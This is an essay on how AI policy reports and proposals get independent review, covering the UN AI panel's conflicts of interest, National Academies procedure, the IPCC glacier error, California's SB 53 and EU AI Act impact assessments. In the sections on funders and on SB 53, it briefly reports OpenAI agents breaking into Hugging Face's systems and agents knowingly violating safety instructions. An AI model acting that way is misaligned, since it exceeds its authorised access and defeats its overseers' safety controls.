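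The European Commission has stricter rules for the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the EU's AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the Act (European Commission, *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel*, 2025). Under an implementing regulation from the Commission (2025), experts submit a declaration of interests with their application and update it before their appointment and whenever their circumstances change. The AI Office can dismiss those who fail to do so. According to the regulation's recitals, panel members should be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

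### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN's scientific panel has faced the most public argument so far about the independence of AI experts. It reviews research rather than policy recommendations, but it also had to find people who know the subject and are not beholden to anyone.

Governments argued over the UN panel's conflict-of-interest rules from the start. According to Morse and colleagues, the first draft of the founding resolution, from March 2025, required experts to disclose their interests. A later draft (United Nations, 2025) only "encourages" candidates to do so, and the next UN draft, dated 24 June, "requires" it. The final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and to keep doing so after their appointment. It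 allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and bars UN employees. It requires donations to the panel to be made public, but not members' disclosures.

The UN received more than 2,600 applications to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, from over 140 countries, during an open call in autumn 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Secretary-General Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. He then recommended forty people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

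The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports the debate. The United States voted against appointing the panel because it thought the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, not because of its members. Ukraine abstained. Its representative said that the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and called this a potential conflict of interest. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

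Britain had to ask because the resolution contained no such procedures. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, recalls that governments disagreed about how much influence they should have, but nearly all wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies. Even so, four of the panel's forty members have their main job at a US technology giant.

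The panel published its first report in July 2026, after three months of work and more than sixty virtual meetings. The panel named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund as its donors. Members served in a personal capacity and had promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that this was not enough. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the panel had named its donors but not how much each had given, whether in money or in kind, or on what conditions. The panel also had not published its members' declarations of interests. They said that none of this was evidence of capture, but objected that the public had to take the panel's independence on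 trust.

They also objected to how the panel had used evidence. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, for example when estimating how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks. Companies can influence a review through the data even when it excludes their staff, so reviewers should record who produced each important piece of evidence as well as who pays each reviewer.

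The panel's report presents a "broad consensus" among the forty members and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues misquote this slightly, but they also object, rightly, that it doesn't show who disagreed about what. They add that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they argue that without an account of how the panel chose its topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership.

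Tucker and colleagues proposed that the panel publish its methods, the records of its deliberations and its members' disagreements. They also wanted full declarations of interests, a standing committee to enforce rules on recusal (when a member withdraws from a discussion because of a conflict), and pooled funding that no single donor could tie to a particular report. Finally, they proposed separating the panel's scientific work from its secretariat in the UN's digital office, which has policy aims of its own.

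The critics had ties too. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the critique had received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear below the article, so readers can judge whether they matter.

A week later, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticised the panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who develop and train the models. Salvaggio thought the panel had made a political choice while trying to be neutral. A reviewer with a different view of the subject might reveal that kind of slant, but a declaration of interests would not.

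The panel does not seem to have replied directly and publicly to Tucker and colleagues, but its *FAQ*, written before the July report, answers one of their questions. They had asked whether governments might filter the panel's work, as governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. According to the *FAQ*, the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, and the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. On conflicts of interest, the *FAQ* only repeats that members must disclose them.

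### What other bodies do with declarations

Tucker and colleagues compare three international bodies that collect declarations of interests but differ in who can see them. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. At the IPCC, a standing committee reviews the declarations in confidence. Oweke adds that the IPCC's member governments set its conflict rules jointly, whereas the UN's AI panel must write its own.

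Publication lets journalists, rivals and former colleagues notice a tie that an expert left out. A confidential committee has to rely mainly on what experts disclose, although they may disclose more if they know the details will stay private. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency's approach for the UN panel because the panel itself warns about concentrated power in AI.

Publishing reviewers' ties in full would also suit most reviews of AI policy reports. A dozen reviewers' ties fit on one page, which the organiser can publish with the review. If the reviewers must stay anonymous to the authors during the review, the organiser can publish the page afterwards.

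### Shared funders, networks and public positions

Pay from a company is the easiest tie to spot. A reviewer without it may still depend on the same foundation for funding as the authors, belong to their social circle, or have spent years arguing for the policy under review.

The UN panel became the subject of a dispute about funders in September 2026. On 21 September, it published a brief on OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

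The UN has a reasonable case. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed the members' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. The brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was also critical of OpenAI. It concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions.

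Harsh findings about a company do not rule out every bias. A donor who also pays for safety research might welcome evidence of danger, because it makes that research look more important. The members' promise not to take instructions doesn't settle the matter either, because critics of funder ties worry mainly that donors choose people who already agree with them and who hope for another grant. The UN could address much of this concern by publishing which members withdrew from which parts of the work.

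Kahl writes about Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU's scientific panel. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, and in April 2025 it announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute he founded. In July 2025 he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds AI safety research. The programme later awarded up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he also founded.

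The government told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing individual grants. That is an important safeguard, and the money goes to LawZero rather than to Bengio. Kahl replies that board members might still influence a programme's priorities before anyone applies. The government did not answer when asked which interests board members had declared or whether any had recused themselves. Kahl directs these questions at the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. Each institution checked its own decision, but none has shown that it considered the roles together.

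One appointment can also lead to another. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page introduces Bengio as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. An organiser who chooses reviewers by reputation may therefore be relying on an earlier organiser's choice.

Shared networks raise a similar problem. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money, has grown too close to AI companies. If that is right, a reviewer from the movement may be less independent of industry than a list of employers suggests. But the movement has also trained and funded many of the people who study catastrophic risks from AI, and excluding them all would remove much of the expertise needed to test whether a model is dangerous. A shared funder also doesn't prove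 that money formed anyone's opinion, since many researchers held their views before they received a grant.

Even honest reviewers from one network may make the same mistakes because they have read the same papers and trust the same people. Suppose that each of two reviewers has a probability *p* of missing a flaw, and that the correlation between their misses is *r*. The chance that both miss it is

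*p*<sup>2</sup> + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.5 and the reviewers are independent, both miss the flaw 25% of the time. If *r* is 0.6, both miss it 40% of the time, so the second reviewer adds much less. These numbers are illustrative, but this is why the two reviewers of a claim should not come from the same network, even if neither has done anything wrong.

People who would personally gain or lose money from the recommendation, the authors' colleagues, and anyone who decides on the authors' grants should serve as witnesses at most. A researcher who shares a funder with the authors can serve as a reviewer if the organiser publishes the tie and chooses another reviewer for the same claim who doesn't have that funder. Most people who know enough to review a licensing plan have already formed a view on it, so the organiser should not exclude someone for taking a public position on the policy,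 but should also invite someone with the opposite view.

### Signs of a badly chosen panel

The clearest warning sign of a badly chosen panel is an organiser who cannot say which claim each reviewer is there to test. Such panels tend to have several eminent machine-learning researchers and nobody who has run an inspectorate, so nobody properly checks the claims about staffing and legal authority. Titles can hide this gap, because "AI expert" can mean someone who trains models or someone who writes about their ethics.

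If the list of reviewers largely overlaps with the people thanked in the acknowledgements, the authors are mostly hearing again from people they have already consulted. A panel is nearly as suspect if no member has ever publicly criticised the type of policy under review, even when the members come from many countries and institutions.

AI companies and a small number of foundations pay for so much AI research that if a dozen specialists all declare no ties, the declaration form probably covered only their current employers. A better form would also cover shares, consulting, recent grants, pending job applications and work with the authors.

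Some UN bodies on AI were never meant to be independent reviewers. In July 2026, Common Dreams reported that the ITU was convening a commission on AI co-chaired by Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, with Amazon's chief executive and an Anthropic co-founder among its members. Executives like these could be useful witnesses on what a licence would cost their companies, but their approval of it would be an endorsement rather than an independent review.

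## Reviewing a draft report in writing

Reviewers need a finished draft to read, and somebody has to check what the authors do with their comments. The US National Academies provide for both in the procedure they use for their own reports:

1. The authors complete the draft, and all of them confirm that they are satisfied with it.
2. Independent reviewers receive the whole draft, the Statement of Task (the questions the authors had to answer) and a list of review criteria, which serves as the charge.
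3. The reviewers comment in writing on anything they like, but pay particular attention to the criteria.
4. The Academies remove the reviewers' names and pass the comments to the authors.
5. The authors consider every comment and submit a revised draft.
6. One or two outside experts act as arbiters and decide whether the revised draft deals with the comments adequately. They can suggest more changes or recommend sign-off.
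7. The Academies' Office of Peer Review signs off, and all the authors approve the revised draft. Only then may the sponsor or the public see the report or learn its findings.

Each reviewer needs the complete draft because many mistakes show up only when one part is compared with another. The chapter on costs might assume a higher compute threshold than the chapter on breakout time, and two reviewers who saw one chapter each would miss the inconsistency. A ban on releasing the draft early also helps, because authors find it hard to drop a claim they have already defended in public.

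An organiser can add narrower questions to the charge, such as whether an inspector could detect a training run split across five sites, and on what evidence.

This kind of review can be quick. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), an examination of how the UN's climate panel works, was reviewed in August 2010, with twelve reviewers and two arbiters, and published on the 30th. The Council, a body of national science academies, follows nearly the same review steps as the National Academies. However, both arbiters sat on the Council's board, so although they were outside the committee that wrote the report, they belonged to the organisation that published it.

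### What reviewers check in a recommendation

The National Academies expect a report to support every recommendation with evidence, analysis and argument, and to admit where the evidence is uncertain or incomplete. The explanation might include the pros and cons of the alternatives, including doing nothing, and the reasons for preferring one. A draft that proposes licensing might therefore have to explain why a licence is better than a simple duty to report large training runs.

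Each recommendation must also address a specific actor and fall within that actor's authority or capabilities. "Governments should limit dangerous training runs" is not addressed to a specific actor, while "Congress should create a licensing agency" meets both requirements. For "The president should impose interim safeguards", a reviewer would ask which statute allows it, and authors who cannot name one should address Congress instead. The National Academies add that recommendations about organisations, budgets or statutes may need extra review inside the institution, and creating a licensing agency involves all three.

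Authors who base a recommendation mainly on a value judgement, or on their collective opinion, must say so and give adequate reasons. "We consider 18 months the least warning a government should accept" makes clear that this is the authors' judgement, but it still needs a reason, such as how long an emergency response takes to organise.

Reviewers judge whether the evidence and argument are sound, not whether they agree with the conclusion. A lawyer who dislikes licensing can still find the legal argument sound, and supporters of licensing can point out mistakes in the breakout calculation. An organiser can therefore invite opponents without giving them a veto. For the same reason, a reviewer's name at the front of a report is not an endorsement. The InterAcademy Council's reviewers, for example, did not see the final draft before its release.

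The National Academies have an easier task than most groups that write AI policy reports, because they decline work that lacks a sufficient evidence base and avoid projects that would require value judgements. Many AI safety proposals would be excluded on both grounds. Reviewers of a licensing plan will more often have to reply that nobody knows, and their charge should say that this is an acceptable answer.

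### A response log for the licence

The InterAcademy Council requires authors to answer comments in writing, and its arbiters evaluate the answers. A response log puts the comments, answers and evaluations in one table. The three comments below, on the compute-threshold licence, are fictional.

| Reviewer's comment | Bad answer | Good answer and change | Arbiter's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time will not stay at 18 months. If the computation needed to match GPT-4 halves every six months, it will be down to nine months within half a year. | We thank the reviewer and now note that thresholds may need updating. | Agreed. We now claim nine months instead of 18, state the halving time we assume, and require the agency to revise the threshold every six months. | Bad answer returned, because the 18-month claim still stands. Good answer accepted, if the cost estimate includes the smaller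 companies that each revision brings under the licence. |
| A developer could split a run across five sites, each below the reporting limit. | We spoke to several engineers who did not share this concern. | We disagree in part. The limit covers all the computation behind one model, wherever it takes place, and cloud companies would report their customers' totals. We now admit that this would miss a developer who owns its chips and hides some of them. | Bad answer returned, because unnamed conversations are not evidence. Good answer accepted, because it gives a reason and discloses the remaining gap. |
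| The extra warning is not worth the harm to open-source developers. | Our experts agree that the warning is essential. | This is a value judgement, and we now label it as one. We have added an estimate of how many open-source developers the licence would affect, so that Congress can weigh the two. | Bad answer returned, because expertise cannot settle the matter. Good answer accepted, with no ruling on the trade-off itself. |

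An arbiter learns little from counting changes, because even the bad answer about breakout time adds a sentence to the report. A good answer corrects the claim that the reviewer challenged or supports it better. The authors may also reject a comment, as they partly do with the one about split runs, if they give a reason that an outsider can check.

At the InterAcademy Council, if the authors and the arbiters still cannot agree after several rounds, the co-chairs decide. A think tank whose director commissioned the report has nobody as neutral to make that decision, but it could promise in advance to print the arbiter's objection beside the recommendation.

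### How the IPCC missed the glacier error

A mistake by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows how a review can fail when nobody makes the authors act on comments. In its 2007 report on the effects of climate change, the IPCC said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The authors took the date from a report by the conservation group WWF. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) traces it further back, to a news report in *New Scientist*. According to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on*, the glaciologist Graham Cogley, who was among the first to raise the alarm, believed somebody had misread the year 2350 in a 1996 UNESCO report.

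The IPCC keeps a record of every review comment and the authors' response, so the InterAcademy Council could look up what the reviewers had said. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. The second draft drew twelve expert comments, two of them about the false claim. David Saltz, an ecologist, noticed that in the next sentence the glaciers only shrank to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, and wrote, "You just said it will disappear." The authors noted, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim was true of the very large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the region, and cited measurements suggesting that they were growing. The authors noted that they could not get hold of the references and would consider them for the final version, but they left the text as it was.

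The Indian government had more success with a related claim. The draft summary for policymakers stated that the glaciers would shrink to a fifth of their area by the 2030s. India asked the authors to support this "very drastic conclusion" with a reference or delete it, and they deleted it. But The Hindu pointed out that India did not object to the even more drastic sentence in the main report, apparently because the Indian reviewers had read only the twenty-page summary.

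The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully, and the review editors, who are the IPCC's nearest equivalent to arbiters, for not making them do so. This is fair, but neither Saltz nor Fowler had written that 2035 was wrong. The authors could have satisfied Saltz by changing "disappear" to "shrink" and keeping the false date. To catch the error, a review editor would have had to follow up Fowler's references or ask where the date came from. The review also lacked a reader with the right expertise. Georg Kaser, another glaciologist, told MIT Technology Review that any of the glaciologists working on the IPCC's physical-science report would have caught the mistake if they had read the chapter carefully.

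The number of comments probably made things worse. The Asia chapter received 882 expert comments on its first draft, and 526 from experts and 145 from governments on its second. Harold Shapiro, the economist who chaired the InterAcademy Council's review, suggested that the comments may have overwhelmed the chapter's writers, though he called this "just my inference", according to Scientific American's *Shades of "Gray Literature"*. The review editors were also not fully independent, since the people in charge of preparing the report had selected them.

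The InterAcademy Council recommended that the IPCC use a process the National Academies had recently adopted, in which the people overseeing the review first summarise the most significant issues and the authors then answer those in detail. The Council wanted the IPCC's authors to answer other substantive comments briefly and not to answer editorial ones. The organiser of a smaller review can do the same by marking the most important comments in the response log.

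### Reviewing evidence without recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report*, the assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs, avoids many disputes by making no specific policy recommendations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had outside subject-matter experts read early drafts of the second edition. They then sent a consolidated draft to an advisory panel with nominees from more than thirty countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The eighteen industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

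Because of this separation, nominees from China, India and the EU can check the same evidence on cyberattacks without their governments having to agree on a licence. Readers who oppose regulation also have less reason to suspect that the writers chose the evidence to suit a proposal.

The drawback is that reviewers don't check most of what a recommendation depends on. In the licensing example, the review helps to establish whether advanced models are dangerous and, to some extent, whether safeguards work. But none of the reviewers had to judge whether a licensing agency could hire enough inspectors, what a licence would cost or whether developers would move abroad. A think tank arguing for a licence can therefore cite the *International AI Safety Report* as expert-reviewed evidence of the danger, but not as expert support for licensing.

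The writers also have full discretion over the report's content. They incorporate feedback "where appropriate" and mention no arbiter in their account of the process, so it is closer to a very thorough consultation than to the National Academies' procedure. Overruled panel members do have some recourse, because the procedures published by the UK government allow the report to include dissenting views.

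### Open comments on California's report

California combined a closed review with an open one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern the most advanced models. Their working group's draft had 24 named reviewers, ten of them from the University of California, Berkeley, where one of the three leaders is a dean. The group published the draft in March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. It received more than sixty submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. In June, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which summarises the public comments and the changes to the draft.

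Three weeks after the final version appeared, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments to another bill, SB 53, that drew on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) calls the law "responsive to the recommendations". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) says more precisely that the bill incorporates some of them.

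| Topic | What commenters said | What changed in the final report | What the law does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | All saw significant flaws. Some thought thresholds necessary anyway, and others wanted a firmer dismissal. | Stronger criticism of relying on training compute alone, and more on the need for updates | Covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
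| Whistleblowers | The draft should say more about protections, including existing ones. | A mention of protection for people who are not employees | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks, but not contractors |
| Incident reports | Terms such as "adverse event" lacked precise definitions. | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition | Requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days, and lets the public report them too |
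| Outside evaluation | Evaluators lack standards and access to models. | A clarification that proposed legal protections are for outside researchers, not AI companies | Requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to undergo audits |
| The state's capacity | California may lack the expertise to regulate AI, and a few commenters doubted that meaningful oversight was possible. | Little, because the group treated the topic as out of scope | Gives new duties to existing agencies |

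Readers cannot trace any of these changes to a particular comment. Bommasani and colleagues attribute them jointly to further review, feedback and the rapid pace of the field. They write that they hold "different views" on many of the criticisms, but they do not answer each one, which a response log would have required. Their summary covers only the public submissions, so nobody outside the group knows what the 24 reviewers said.

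Treating the state's capacity as out of scope was a mistake, at least by the National Academies' criteria, because almost any regulation depends partly on the claim that an agency can do its job. An arbiter would probably have sent those comments back for a proper answer.

Legislators followed the advice on thresholds only in part. Bommasani and colleagues had concluded that training compute works best as an easily applied first filter, and SB 53 uses it in roughly that way. But the law's second filter is revenue, and they had warned against ordinary measures of company size because small companies can build influential and risky models. The advice had its clearest influence on the rules for updating the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, considering whether developers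 can tell early on that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These closely match three considerations in the working group's report.

According to the Assembly committee, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by removing other proposals from the bill, including independent audits starting in 2030 and whistleblower protection for contractors. Even after a review improves a recommendation, legislators may bargain it away.

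SB 53's narrow definition of an incident soon caused trouble. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which Wiener called a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack. Bommasani and colleagues had a good reason to start with a narrow definition, since a flood of trivial reports can hide the serious ones, and they also advised reviewing the criteria regularly. But a reviewer could have tested the legal definition before the law passed by listing ten incidents the state would want to hear about and checking which ones the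 definition left out.

### Whether to publish the comments

The National Academies name the reviewers when they release a report, but they never publish the comments. They also ask reviewers to delete the draft and not to discuss their comments. This confidentiality lets reviewers write freely, which matters in a field as small as AI safety.

The glacier error is the best argument for publishing review comments. The IPCC had kept a detailed record of them and put it online, so the InterAcademy Council could show which ones the IPCC's authors had ignored. The Council kept the review of its own report confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether its authors and arbiters did any better. California took a middle course, summarising comments without naming the commenters but leaving them free to publish their own. LawAI published its comments and the AI Alliance published *Feedback on the Draft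 Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, so readers can compare both submissions with the summary.

An organiser can publish comments without letting everyone submit them. People who answered the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire generally supported open review because it brings in more points of view. But they warned about thousands of comments, early leaks to the press and organised campaigns to overwhelm the authors. Some suggested requiring reviewers to support their comments with evidence or citations.

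For a report with about a dozen reviewers, the organiser should publish the response log and the arbiter's rulings along with the report, and list the reviewers' names separately. This gives the reviewers only limited anonymity. If only one of them has audited data centres, the authors, and later the readers, will guess who wrote a comment about hidden training runs. The organiser should therefore tell reviewers before they start what will be published, and offer to paraphrase anything that would identify them.

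Some comments are too dangerous to print in full. Explaining exactly how to hide a training run from inspectors helps the authors fix their scheme, but publishing the explanation would also help a developer evade it. The published log can instead record that a reviewer found a way around the inspections, and whether the arbiter thinks the authors have fixed the problem.

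## Checking options, costs and benefits before a proposal becomes law

When a government turns a recommendation into a bill, it often writes an impact assessment, an analysis of the proposal's options, costs and benefits. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, publishes its assessments and the opinions of the board that reviews them, so outsiders can see how this review worked on two AI laws.

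The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) for the AI Act shows what an assessment contains. The Commission describes the problem and explains why the EU, rather than national governments, should deal with it. It then compares five options: a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, separate rules for each sector, binding requirements for high-risk uses, the same requirements plus voluntary codes of conduct for other uses, and binding requirements for all AI. It prefers the fourth option and estimates its benefits, costs, and effects on small companies and public budgets.

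### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft assessment before the Commission adopts the proposal. Its rules of procedure (2023) provide for a chair, four members from the Commission's own staff and four on temporary contracts. IIEA's *Role of the EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, a briefing from an Irish think tank, adds that the Commission recruits the four temporary members externally and that members serve for three years. The European Commission's *Members of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board* lists only seven names for the nine seats.

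The Commission appoints all the members and supplies their staff, so the Board is less independent than an outside reviewer. But members aren't allowed to take instructions or to discuss a proposal with the companies and groups it directly concerns. The rules don't require any member to know about AI, though the Board can ask an outside expert for technical advice.

The department that wrote the draft submits it at least four weeks before a closed meeting with the Board. The department receives a list of the main issues two working days before the meeting and a written opinion within three working days after it. The opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. The Board judges the analysis rather than the policy, so a positive opinion means only that the Commissioners have enough information to decide.

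After a negative opinion, the department must revise the draft and resubmit it. A second negative opinion is normally final, but according to IIEA, one of the Commission's vice-presidents can still put the proposal to the Commissioners, who decide whether to go ahead. The Board can therefore delay a law but not veto it. It publishes its opinion only after the Commission has adopted the proposal, so the public can't use it to influence that decision, but the European Parliament and national governments can use it when they negotiate the final text.

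The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2026) wants the Board to be a "real gatekeeper", so that a proposal cannot advance if the Commission ignores the Board's negative opinion. This would give departments a stronger reason to fix their analysis. But it would also let nine appointees block a law because its benefits are hard to measure, a particular danger for AI safety laws.

The Commission did not go that far when it reformed the system in April 2026. Under the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Board will examine more proposals, but it will give verdicts only on major ones and make recommendations on targeted or urgent ones. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, objected that the reform does nothing to strengthen the Board's independence or mandate. Each assessment will start with a "matrix of key impacts", which determines what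 the department analyses in depth. For an AI safety law, reviewers should check that matrix early, because a department could leave out a rare disaster before anyone has estimated its cost.

### Two opinions on the AI Act

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) reviewed the AI Act's assessment twice. Its first opinion, in December 2020, was negative for three main reasons. The draft assessment did not explain how the Act would fit with planned rules on liability for harm from AI. It described the legal form of the options but not their content, and it did not explain why the Commission had discarded some of them. It also did not show how much the regulated uses would cost, so the Board could not tell whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market. The Board also asked for a firm justification of the four banned practices and a clear definition and list of high-risk systems.

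The Board complained that it could not tell how high the compliance costs would be, but Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, later wrote that the Board had rejected the draft because it predicted high costs.

Two months later, the Commission submitted a new draft, which now explained what each option contained and gave the criteria for calling a use high-risk. The draft applied these criteria to a pool of possible uses, including 132 from an international standards document. It also gave reasons for rejecting alternatives, such as a complete ban on remote face recognition in public places, and compared the Act's costs with those of earlier laws. An annex to the published assessment lists the Board's criticisms beside the Commission's answers.

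In March 2021 the Board noted "significant improvements" and gave a positive opinion, even though some of the uncertainty about costs that had contributed to the draft's rejection in December remained. It found that the Commission had still not clearly justified its cost figures or given their sources, and it asked why some of them differed from those in the study the Commission had paid for. It was still hard to judge whether the costs would keep small companies out.

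The Board told the department to follow its recommendations before consulting the rest of the Commission, but it did not issue another opinion, so no arbiter reviewed the last round of answers. The Commission described its method at greater length and added a passage on support for small companies. In that passage, it concedes that the support would not fully offset the costs, and that whether some companies stay out of certain markets will depend on the competition they face. Yet earlier in the same section, it still concludes that the requirements would create no barrier to entry. An arbiter rereading the whole section would probably have noticed the contradiction.

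### The cost to one small company

The Board attached the Commission's cost table to its second opinion. The easiest way to check the table is to apply it to one company. Suppose a company with eight employees builds and operates a face-recognition system for stadium entrances. The Commission's proposal treats this use as high-risk, and the company would normally need an outside assessment.

| Cost | First year | Each later year |
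|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | None given |
| Human oversight of the system | €5,000–8,000 | €5,000–8,000 |
| Outside review of the documentation | €3,000–7,500 | None given |
| Audit of quality management | €3,000–6,000 | €2,400 |
| Total | €17,000–28,500 | €7,400–10,400 |

The Commission gives only daily and hourly rates for the audits, so the table is based on an assumed three days in the first year and eight hours in each later year. Over five years, the company would pay between €46,600 and €70,100. The Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, so the first year's bill would add 10–17% to the development cost.

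The biggest omission is the cost of setting up a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control the quality of its products. The Commission assumed that the company already has one. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the think tank that carried out the Commission's supporting study with two partners, puts the cost of a new system at €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. If the set-up figure, which includes the outside assessment, replaces the last two costs in the table, the first-year bill rises to €204,000–345,000, about twelve times as much.

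The Commission also left out about €10,700 for making the system accurate and robust, because it assumed that companies do this anyway. It gave no figure for sales lost while the company waits for its assessment. It estimated that each country would need 1–25 full-time staff to supervise the law but did not convert this into euros. For the EU itself, the published assessment gives five staff in the table and ten in the text, and nobody seems to have noticed the error.

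The Commission marked every benefit it listed as "not quantifiable" or "not directly quantifiable", and the Board did not object in either opinion. The benefits were fewer risks to safety and rights, more trust and legal certainty, wider use of AI, and more beneficial applications. A reader can therefore estimate what the stadium company would pay, but not whether the public would get enough in return.

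### Why estimates of the total differed

The Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025, excluding verification costs. In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry American think tank ITIF, published a far higher estimate, €31 billion over five years. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that compliance could cost a small or mid-sized company up to €400,000 for one high-risk system.

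Both sides relied on the CEPS study. The €31 billion is almost exactly 17% of the higher of two forecasts for total AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025. The 17% is the cost of compliance for a company that meets none of the requirements beforehand, or about €29,300 for a system that costs €170,000. Changing one assumption at a time brings the estimate for 2025 down to the Commission's range.

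| Assumptions | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI investment (€66 billion) | €11.3 billion |
| 17% of high-risk investment, if a tenth of the total is high-risk | €1.1 billion |
| 5% of high-risk investment instead of 17% | €330 million |
| 5%, with the lower investment forecast (€32 billion) | €160 million |

CEPS was right to reject the first of these estimates, because the Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk uses. Mueller replied in Tech Monitor that sectors making up as much as 35% of the European economy are exposed to the Act. But it covers only specific uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place. Mueller's criticism that the 10% share was arbitrary was stronger, since legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

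The reduction from 17% to 5% is harder to judge. The Commission excluded the cost of accuracy and robustness because companies need them to sell their products. It excluded the cost of human oversight because the system's user pays for it. It then cut the remaining costs by about a third to allow for work that companies would do even without a law.

Mueller argued that if companies already do so much, the law is less necessary. A Commission spokesperson replied that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". That may be a good reason for a law, but it doesn't fully answer Mueller. If companies would do a third of the work anyway, the law should get no credit for the benefits of that third. Reviewers should check that costs and benefits are measured against the same forecast of what would happen without the law.

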